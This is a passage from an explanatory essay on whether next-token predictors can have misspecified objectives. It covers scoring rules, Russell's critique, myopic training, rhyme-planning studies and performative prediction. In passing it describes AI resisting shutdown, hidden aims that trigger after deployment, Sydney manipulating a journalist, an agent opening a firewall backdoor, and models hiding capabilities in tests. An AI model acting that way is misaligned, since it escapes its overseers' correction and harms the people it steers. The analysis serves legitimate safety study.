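# Whether next-token predictors have objectives that can be misspecified

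## What a predictor is trained to do, and what counts as its objective

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. After "happy", for example, it should rate "birthday" a likelier next word than "under". *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) dates the study of such models to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov in 1913, and says that until recently they were used for modest tasks such as speeding up typing on phones. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, start with the same task at a far greater scale. Engineers train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train them further to behave as assistants.

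AI safety researchers have long worried about machines that pursue a badly specified objective. They disagree about whether this worry applies to predictors, which are systems trained to give probabilities for data they have not yet seen. Unlike a chess program, which works towards checkmate, a program that predicts text does not obviously work towards anything outside the text, and several proposals for safe advanced AI rely on that difference. Critics answer that predictions can change what people do, and so change the events that determine the predictor's score, or that a model trained on human writing may acquire human aims. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "objective", which people use in at least three senses.

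### Next-token prediction and its loss

The unit of prediction is the token, which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, illustrates training with a chunk of five tokens. The model receives the first four, and the correct answers are the second through fifth, so the chunk yields four predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. A mask inside the model ensures that each prediction uses only the tokens before the one being predicted.

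At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p, measured in nats. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 4.605 when p is 0.01. The average penalty over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. Training repeatedly calculates how that average would change with each of the model's internal numbers and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, working through the whole body of text.

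The logarithm has a useful consequence. Suppose the next word in some context is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and the earlier text doesn't determine which it will be.

| Probability reported for "tea" | Cost when "tea" comes | Cost when "coffee" comes | Average cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
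| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

Suppose the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. If a model gives "tea" probability p, its average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. A higher p reduces the loss a little each time "tea" comes next but increases it a lot each time "coffee" does. Even at p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 nats, because the context doesn't determine the next word. Training can remove only the loss above that figure.

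A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and statisticians call it proper if honest probabilities score best on average. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact definition. A rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, where S(p, q) is the average score of forecast p when outcomes follow the true distribution q. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than q scores worse. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and cross-entropy is that score with its sign reversed. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. In the tea example, this rule rewards exaggeration, because the honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average while a forecast of 1.0 scores 0.70.

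"Honest" here means only that the reported probabilities match the true chances of each continuation. If seven writers in ten repeat a false belief, the report with the lowest expected loss gives the false continuation a probability of 0.7. Sebastian Raschka points out that the loss includes no direct labels for factual correctness or helpfulness. Oesterheld and colleagues make explicit that the guarantee also requires that the forecast not affect the outcome. The calculation above met this condition because the true chance of "tea" stayed at 0.7 whatever the model reported. But a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may prompt readers to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The guarantee does not cover such cases of performative prediction, where the prediction changes the outcome it is about.

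A finished assistant has been trained to do more than predict text. According to Russell, ChatGPT's developers first continued its training on thousands of conversations between paid participants, which is still imitation of text. Then they had people rank the system's answers, derived a measure of quality from the rankings, and trained the system to score well on that measure. This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimises a rough stand-in for what people want, so the old worry about badly specified objectives applies to it directly. Whether the worry also applies to the underlying predictor is a harder question.

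### Russell's critique of fixed objectives

The best-known form of the old worry about misspecified objectives comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" that has guided AI since its beginnings. In this model, the intelligence of a machine depends on how well its choices are likely to serve the goals people give it, and "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". This works for simulated Go, where winning is all that anyone wants from the program. In the real world, Russell argues, people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, completely and correctly. He concludes that the standard model, "despite all its achievements, is a mistake", and would replace it with machines that stay uncertain about what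 people want and look for evidence in how people behave.

The testimony calls the resulting failure the King Midas problem: "AI systems pursuing fixed objectives that are misspecified". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too.

Greater capability makes such an omission more harmful. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with Russell, gives the example of a robot that can only roll around a laboratory. It will carry out "go to the lift" much as its makers intended, because they can foresee nearly everything it might do. A system with many more options can satisfy an instruction in ways nobody foresaw, and some of those ways will use up things the instruction left out.

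*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a formal version of this. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a machine's objective includes only some of them. If the objective rises with every attribute it includes, and optimisation settles at some point, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can still reduce it to increase an included one, so optimisation has not settled. The result assumes that such trades are always available, so it describes an idealised optimiser, and a real system might stop well before omitted attributes reach their minimum.

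Correction by the users may not help. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a superintelligent machine would try to prevent being switched off, even if it had no wish to survive. A machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, so staying on is useful for nearly any objective. The users' attempts to fix the objective would also be obstacles to achieving it, so the machine would work against them.

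Russell's usual example is a social media feed designed to maximise clicks, which learns to change its users so that their clicks become more predictable. In his testimony, he says the evidence for this comes from theoretical analysis and simulations, and he attributes the lack of large-scale experiments to the platforms' secrecy.

The implications for next-token prediction are less clear. Russell counts statisticians who minimise an expected loss among the users of the standard model, so cross-entropy training fits the description. But Midas, the theorem and the off switch all involve something that selects among states of the world, while cross-entropy on stored text ranks only reports of probabilities. Russell's complaint about language models also differs from the Midas problem, in which the designers know what objective they specified. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell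 (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers train these models to imitate humans, without specific objectives to achieve, that this is expected to produce human-like objectives, and that nobody can determine what those objectives are.

### Loss, incentive and learned goal

The word "objective" can mean three things. The training loss is the number that training lowers. An incentive is a reward that the scoring method offers for some behaviour; here, the relevant behaviour is changing the world instead of describing it. A learned goal is an aim the trained model itself pursues. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word can have any one of these without the other two.

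A predictive keyboard can run on a table of word pairs, fitted to an archive of old messages by counting the pairs to lower a training loss. Its suggestions can't change messages that were already sent, so only better predictions can lower the loss. It would be odd to say that a table of counts has a goal, even though it has a training loss.

Now the company installs the table on phones, stops all training, and begins to grade its keyboards by how often the user's next word matches the suggestion. People tend to accept suggestions, so a keyboard that steered everyone toward stock phrases would earn a higher grade. The grading therefore creates an incentive to steer users, even though no training is reducing a loss and the table cannot change and has no goal.

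The final case replaces the table with a large language model whose training text included many salespeople's letters, and it removes the grading. Tracking what the writer wants helps the model predict such letters well. When a user begins something that reads like a pitch, the model's suggestions might therefore move, sentence after sentence, towards closing the sale. The training loss measured only how well the model predicted letters already written, so making a sale never lowered it, and nobody scores the suggestions now. If the model does work towards the sale, that goal belongs to the model rather than to the loss or a grader.

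Russell thinks this last possibility is reasonable to expect. Human writers choose words to serve larger aims, and a model that imitates those choices may acquire the aims as "modes", which a conversation can activate much as it activates French or German in a multilingual model. The modes can conflict, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Russell's evidence is the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, urged the journalist Kevin Roose at length to leave his wife and returned to the subject whenever he tried to change it. This evidence is suggestive, but a model with no goal could have produced the same transcript by continuing a lovesick character's lines in the most likely way.

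Other publications also distinguish how a model behaves from what goals it has. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for models that act as though they had goals of their own. It opens with an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models hid capabilities and resisted correction in staged tests, but that studies have not shown that deployed frontier models have lasting malign objectives. Agents and deployed assistants have also had training well beyond prediction, so their behavior is weak evidence about a pure predictor. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced system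 trained only to imitate humans would threaten human extinction.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

The keyboard's incentive to steer its users had no effect because nothing in the system could respond to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this. A news feed whose owners grade it on how accurately it predicts readers' clicks can improve by predicting its readers better, or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. If people with extreme tastes click more predictably than moderates, for example, the feed could score better with a more extreme readership.

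An incentive to drive the moderates away is then present, because losing them would raise the score. The incentive is revealed if the learning method, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to drive them away more often than chance would explain, and hidden otherwise. A method that adjusts the feed after each click, and doesn't track who has stopped visiting, can leave the incentive hidden. If the owners instead run twenty versions for a month and copy the highest scorers, versions that happened to repel moderates will tend to be among those copied. This reveals the incentive, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. Krueger and colleagues found an effect of this sort in small experiments with automated selection. The incentive is pursued if the feed does drive moderates away. Even a revealed incentive may not be pursued, because the pattern may be too hard to learn or some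 other improvement may raise the score more.

"Pursued" describes only behaviour. A feed could pursue the incentive through habits acquired through selection, without representing moderates or their departure. Such habits would not amount to a learned goal, but they may do the same damage.

The example also shows that accuracy can be a misspecified objective. The owners wanted accurate predictions and graded the feed on them, but they meant better forecasts of the readers they already had. Krueger and colleagues class this as a specification problem and propose managing which incentives a learner can discover. They distinguish this remedy from rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, because that reward would give a feed a reason to suppress good arguments that might change a reader's mind.

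How far Russell's critique applies to a given predictor depends on three questions. The first is whether its predictions can affect the data used to score it. If they cannot, the score does not reward steering the world, however capable the predictor is, though the predictor could still learn a goal in training. If they can, the second question is whether training picks up the effect. With the news feed, the answer depended on the learning method, even though the score was the same. The third question is what determines which forecast people hear when predictions help to bring about what they predict. Several different forecasts might each come true once announced, and the choice among them could be settled by the score, the designers, the person asking, or a goal the model acquired in training.

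## A language model trained on a fixed body of text

During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the text is already written, like the keyboard's archive of old messages, so the model cannot lower its loss by making the text easier to predict. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the model, therefore has no term for any effect of the model's predictions on the text.

### Fitting the data and changing the data

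Let θ stand for the model's parameters (its internal numbers), x for a piece of text, and ℓ(θ, x) for the loss on that text. Suppose for the moment that the text the model meets depends on the model itself, so that x turns up with probability D_θ(x). The expected loss is then

L(θ) = Σ_x D_θ(x) ℓ(θ, x).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇L(θ) = Σ_x D_θ(x) ∇ℓ(θ, x) + Σ_x ℓ(θ, x) ∇D_θ(x).

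The left-hand sum, the fitting term, covers changes to the model that improve its predictions on the text as it stands. The right-hand sum, the influence term, covers changes that make low-loss text more common.

When the text comes from an archive, D does not depend on θ, so the influence term is zero. The training program doesn't estimate the influence term in any case. It averages ∇ℓ over a batch of stored text, which estimates only the fitting term.

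The tea and coffee example shows how the missing term could matter. Suppose people see the model's forecast and some of them follow it, so that the chance of "tea" is 0.35 + 0.5p when the model reports p. At p = 0.7 the true chance is also 0.7, so the forecast is accurate, the fitting term is zero, and a learner that follows only that term settles there. But the influence term is 0.5 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.7), or about −0.42, so a higher p would still lower the loss. The loss reaches its minimum near p = 0.9, where it is 0.545 nats instead of 0.611. At that point "tea" comes about 80% of the time, so the forecast is too high.

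The text also stays fixed within each document. Even if the model predicts the fifth word of a sentence badly, the training program supplies the word the author wrote before the model predicts the sixth. A model that predicts cheerful stories more accurately than sad ones therefore can't make the rest of a sad story easier to predict by favouring cheerful words, because the story continues as written.

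### Preparing for later words

Pretrained models do look ahead in a more limited sense. Most large language models are transformers, networks that apply the same parameters at every position in a text and in which the calculation at each position can use internal results from earlier ones. The loss on a later word therefore depends partly on calculations at earlier positions, and training adjusts those calculations too.

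Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated these effects by treating the parameters at each position i as if they were a separate set, θ_i. If ℓ_j is the expected loss at position j, the gradient becomes

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i adjust the computation at position i to help with a later prediction. All of them belong to the fitting term, since the text is fixed. When a model reads that the butler has mud on his boots, it may compute something that will help it predict the murderer's name 300 pages later, but it can't change who the murderer is.

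What a model computes at one word might help it predict later words for two reasons. In what Wu and colleagues call "pre-caching", the model computes something useless for the current word because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current word happens to help later as well. To measure the difference, they built "myopic" models, in which training never adjusts the calculations at earlier positions to reduce the losses at later ones.

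The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can produce the sum if each position computes its own sine in advance. When the switch was on 1% of the time, about 90% of those sines were never needed. The ordinary model learned to compute them anyway and had a normalised loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

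The results were different for ordinary language. The researchers trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens each.

| Version | What it can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Results that training has also tuned for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Results tuned only for the word at hand | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Results from the finished ordinary model, while its own work serves only the current word | 3.26 |
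| Bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

Access to earlier results lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. The locally myopic model's small advantage suggests that preparing for later words raises the ordinary model's loss on the current word by only about 0.02. So breadcrumbs explain most of the look-ahead at this size. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family of open research models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. These models are tiny by present standards, and the Pythia runs began from models that had already had ordinary training, so they don't show what myopic training from scratch would produce.

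A transformer can also appear to look ahead because it uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that helps at one position tends to happen at others where it is no use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) tests this on a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracks the state of squares that have no bearing on the next legal move, though less well than squares that do. The paper retraces the model's training and measures how much each part of the gradient contributed to tracking these irrelevant squares. The 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for shared parameters and 0.6 to 3.1 for preparation for later moves. The contribution from the immediate next move could have been zero. Information about the future inside a model may therefore be largely a by-product of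 calculations that are useful at other positions.

### Working towards a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a harder case, because a poet has to choose the middle of a line to suit its end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had influenced the earlier words in the line as well as the ending. In another test, they inserted the representation of "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either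 because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some of the plans.

Claude is a closed model that has had assistant training, so outsiders could not repeat the study or test whether a plain predictor does the same. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions without assistant training. They took the average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's internal state at a single token near the end of a poem's first line. With this addition, one of Google's Gemma models wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The two lines differ from the word after "above", well before the rhyme.

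Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle words led to the rhyme. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance, even though nothing now indicated that the line belonged to a poem. The measures were generally higher in bigger models and in instruction-trained ones.

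*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To get "an" right, a model must already represent the noun. Only the model with 14 billion parameters got it right reliably, while the smallest always chose the more common "a". Switching off the representation of "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. On couplets, the larger Qwen models found a rhyme more than half the time and had often identified it in advance, but they seldom used it to choose words well before the rhyme.

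The two teams disagree less than it seems. Maar and colleagues mostly tracked rhyme sounds and averaged over a thousand couplets at a time, so they could detect a faint tendency. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a representation of a particular word influencing particular earlier words, and a faint tendency might not produce one. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small trained models looked only a few tokens ahead on artificial grammars but much further when they had to find a path through a graph. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that where a model stores planning information depends on its size and design, and doesn't follow simply from having that information.

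At first sight these results contradict the claim that pretraining doesn't reward steering. The model picks the word "like" partly because "rabbit" is coming. But human poets do that too, and the archive records their choices. If r is the word that will end the line, then, given everything written so far,

P(next word) = Σ_r P(r) × P(next word | r).

Suppose a line has a 60% chance of ending in "rabbit" and a 40% chance of ending in "habit". Poets who plan to end on "rabbit" write "like" next 50% of the time, while those who plan to end on "habit" do so 5% of the time. The right probability for "like" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, so an accurate predictor has to estimate how the line will end to get the current word right. Pretraining does not reward favouring "rabbit" because rabbit lines are easier to finish, since that would push the probability of "like" above 0.32 and raise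 the loss.

### The case that a pretrained model has no goal of its own

If training rewards only accurate probabilities for text that somebody else controls, it is unclear whose goals appear when the model writes. From 2022, a view spread in AI safety that a pretrained model is best understood as a simulator. On this view, the model is a general rule for how text continues, and the rule produces the people, chatbots and schemers who appear in its output. Supporters compare the rule to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but are not at fault if the student gets a bad mark.

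A model writing a scene between a smuggler and a customs officer gives both of them plausible plans, and may end the scene with either in prison, depending on where the story seems to be going. It would be strange to attribute the smuggler's aims to the model any more than the officer's. Supporters of the comparison state the general claim as a kind of orthogonality, meaning that a predictor can model agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the predictor's own ability. The opening text largely determines which agent appears, so whoever writes it can turn the same model towards many different ends, good or bad.

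Supporters also reject the idea that the model is an agent whose one goal is to predict well. Such an agent should try to make text more predictable, seek more computing power, and resist being switched off, because each would help it predict. Pretraining doesn't teach this behavior. The training program never draws words from the model to see what follows, so the model gets no feedback on the results of its output. Much of the training text also doesn't involve pursuing a goal. For example, predicting the year in a timestamp requires only knowledge.

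The simulator view, which assigns aims to the simulated character instead of the model, is the strongest reason to doubt that Russell's critique of fixed objectives applies to a pretrained model as it stands. But it leaves his other worry largely in place, because a simulated character with an aim is very close to the "modes" that he thinks models may acquire. A person whom the character is trying to manipulate faces much the same risk whether the aim belongs to the character or the model.

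The word "simulator" is also too strong if it means that the model replays, step by step, whatever process produced the text. Some text comes in an order that rules this out. For example, a web page may print a hash, which is a scrambled code computed from a password, before the password itself. The person who made the page had the password first, but a predictor would have to work backwards from the hash. Whether "simulator" is the right name matters less here than the narrower point about incentives, which depends only on how training works. Competing accounts of what a language model is matter more when people try to get useful work out of one.

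### What training rewards and what a model computes

The main objection is that an argument about incentives concerns the training process, while the worry concerns the trained model. Training compares the model's probabilities with the stored words, so any internal process that yields the same probabilities gets the same loss. Suppose two models make identical predictions across the whole archive, and one of them does nothing else. The other also has an aim of its own, say to have its writing copied as widely as possible, but acts on it only when the text shows something the archive never contained, such as a date after the archive ends. Both get the same loss, so the loss cannot be evidence that the aim is absent.

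This makes a learned goal possible but doesn't make it likely. A hidden aim that never helps with prediction takes up parameters that could have helped, and the gradient doesn't push the model towards acquiring one. A goal could more plausibly develop from machinery that does help. The keyboard model trained on salespeople's letters, for instance, needs some way to work out which steps would serve a given end. It would usually take the end from the text, but the same machinery might acquire a default end that remains when the text gives little indication of who is writing. The model would then have something like a goal of its own. The rhyme experiments don't show such a default. In Hanna and Ameisen's models, the features behind "an accountant" seem to represent the word wherever it matters, rather than belong to a separate planning system.

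The machinery a model learns for predicting text could be powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text takes more ability than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list giving the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. A person can make such a list by multiplying, but a system predicting it from left to right has to factor the product. To predict scientific papers and news stories, it would have to anticipate results that researchers had to run an experiment to discover and events that nobody foresaw. To predict a misspelling, it has to know the writer well enough to tell which error is coming. So a model can keep lowering its loss by improving even after it passes the ability of the people who wrote the text.

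Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such systems thought like humans, since they face a different and harder task. If so, human authors are a poor guide to what goes on inside a strong predictor, and we can't assume that any aims it has are also theirs. But as a comment beneath the essay complains, showing that GPT models face a prediction task doesn't establish that they work as predictors, "not Imitators". The loss would reward factoring products of large primes, yet no amount of reward guarantees that training will find a way to do it.

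Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) is mainly about that gap between the task and the system. He is answering people who say that language models can't think because they only predict the next token. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, he points out, and the brain learns largely by predicting sensory input, yet a person solving an equation is thinking about mathematics rather than sex or sensory data. He gives a similar example from Claude, which has to track how many characters are in a line of text to predict where the line will break. Anthropic researchers found that it represents this count along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating the curve. The training task required Claude to predict well but did not dictate this method.

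Alexander is writing about thought and understanding, but his argument also applies to goals. It would be a mistake to conclude either that a model must want to predict tokens because training selected it for predicting them, or that it has no goals because the task contains none. His example of a gap between selection and aims is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children.

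One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that natural selection depends on the effects of animals' actions. An ancestor that found food or frightened off a rival left more descendants, so there was steady pressure to form aims about the world, even if those aims don't match reproduction very well. In the terms used above, evolution includes the influence term, which pretraining leaves out. Humans are therefore good evidence that selection can produce aims other than the one selected for, but much weaker evidence that aims about the world will arise without selection for effects on the world. If a pretrained model has such aims, they more likely come from the human aims recorded in its training text.

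### When the model runs on its own output

To get text from a trained model, a program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's words affect its later inputs. If somebody scored its predictions on this text, D would depend on θ and the influence term would no longer be zero.

Suppose the next sentence of a recipe begins with "Preheat" 70% of the time and "Grandmother" 30% of the time. Oven instructions are easy to predict, with an average loss of 0.1 nats per word, while a family anecdote has an average loss of 2. A system that chose its words to make later ones easier to predict would always write "Preheat", and its loss afterwards would average 0.1 nats per word. A system that followed the true frequencies would average 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.67. Pretraining teaches the true frequencies. The training text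 was fixed, so the model's predictions could not make later text easier to predict, and giving "Preheat" a probability above 70% would have immediately increased its average loss. In ordinary use, nobody scores the generated text, and the parameters no longer change.

The model's output can still take on a direction that no single prediction has. Once a character in the text announces a plan, the announcement stays in the input, so the most likely continuation is usually that the character keeps pursuing it, sometimes for pages. Mistakes persist in a similar way. If the model samples a wrong step in a proof, it then has to continue a proof that contains an error, and people who make one error often make others.

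A model can produce these effects just by accurately continuing the text it is given, without any reward for influencing later text. If a developer continues training with reinforcement learning, the model gets a kind of feedback that pretraining did not provide. Reinforcement learning scores passages the model has generated and makes its earlier choices more or less likely depending on what they led to.

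## A risk score that changes the outcome it predicts

A model's predictions don't change stored text, but many forecasts concern future events, and people act on the forecasts before those events happen. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with a bank that estimates how likely each applicant is to default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the chance of default. The influence term is then no longer zero, even if the bank's software is a simple formula.

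### Two meanings of "the best model"

Perdomo and colleagues describe such situations with a distribution map, D(θ). It gives the mix of customers and outcomes that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. The bank usually doesn't know this map. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

Here Z is a customer together with the outcome of the loan, and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all, so its effect on customers counts in its favour if it makes them easier to predict. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, only has to be the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

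θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ).

In the example where people followed the forecast about tea, 0.7 was the stable forecast and the optimal one was near 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, whose flip can represent whether a bank customer defaults. X is 1 for a customer who looks risky and −1 for one who looks safe. The model's forecast of default is 0.5 + θX, while the true chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much the chance of default depends on X without any forecast, and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, then without a score, 70% of the risky-looking customers and 30% of the safe-looking ones would default. A real bank could not sustain these rates, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

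The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Its average works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. For the stable model the forecast has to equal the true chance, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a risky-looking customer | True chance once the bank uses the model | Average squared loss |
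|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the score | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The model with the lowest loss overstates the risk by ten percentage points. It pushes risky-looking customers closer to certain default and safe-looking ones closer to certain repayment, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. This lowers the loss by 0.019, while the exaggeration adds only 0.010.

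The stable model is accurate, but using it harms risky-looking customers by raising their default rate from 70% to 76.7%. A customer who complained would find no error in the forecast.

### Where retraining leads

A bank that notices its forecasts drifting away from the outcomes will usually fit a new model to the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ).

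In the coin example, each new θ is 0.2 plus a quarter of the old one. Starting from 0.2, the bank gets 0.25, then 0.2625, then 0.2656, with each round reducing the remaining distance to 0.267 to a quarter of what it was. Retraining does not converge to 0.4 because each round treats the latest data as fixed and so accounts only for the fitting term. To reach 0.4, the bank would need a training method that compares models by the losses they produce in use, or a forecaster that seeks a higher score.

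Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under three conditions:

- The data respond gently to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount γ.
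- The loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Under these conditions, a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can cycle without settling. In one of their examples, an event is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends a clear side road after a concert, which so many drivers take that it jams. This app could cycle in a similar way. If it learned only from the latest traffic,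 it might send everyone back to the main road, which would then jam instead.

When the influence is weak, the choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters little. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. With ε = 0.05 in the coin example, the stable θ would be 0.211 and the optimal one 0.222. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is also much harder to confirm than stability. The bank can check that a model is stable with data from using that model alone, but to check that it is optimal, the bank has to know how every alternative would perform on the data that the alternative would itself produce.

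### Whether a public forecast can be right

People worried about such forecasts long before machine learning. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces this concern back to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing observations about human conduct may change that conduct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself.

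The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, and one that brings itself about a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example of the latter was a bank that fails because its depositors come to believe it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) also allows beliefs that are merely arbitrary, as long as a different belief would have led to a different result. It also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause, as the depositors do if they think the bank was failing anyway.

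That mistake is easy to make with automated forecasts too. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions give no error signal, since the forecast comes true. They cite software that forecasts where crime will happen. Police send extra patrols to the forecast area and record more crime there, so the forecast looks correct even if the actual amount of crime hasn't changed.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern's doubt in a 1954 paper, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. They used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right. Let g(p) be the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a forecaster publishes p. The simplest version of the proof requires only that g be continuous. At p = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal for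 some p from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 60% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a poll, but that publishing a predicted share p changes the result to 0.60 − 0.2(p − 0.5) because some voters sympathize with the underdog. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 58%, whereas a published prediction of 58.3% will be correct.

The pollster can't use this proof to find the number, and more than one number may work. In Merton's parable, a forecast that the bank will survive could come true as easily as a forecast that it will fail. The proof also doesn't hold if g jumps, as it may when a school gives extra help to every student whose forecast falls below a cut-off.

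Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can always find suitable predictions efficiently, even when g jumps. His requirement is a form of calibration, which means that an event given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. For every test c in some chosen collection, the forecasts must satisfy

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

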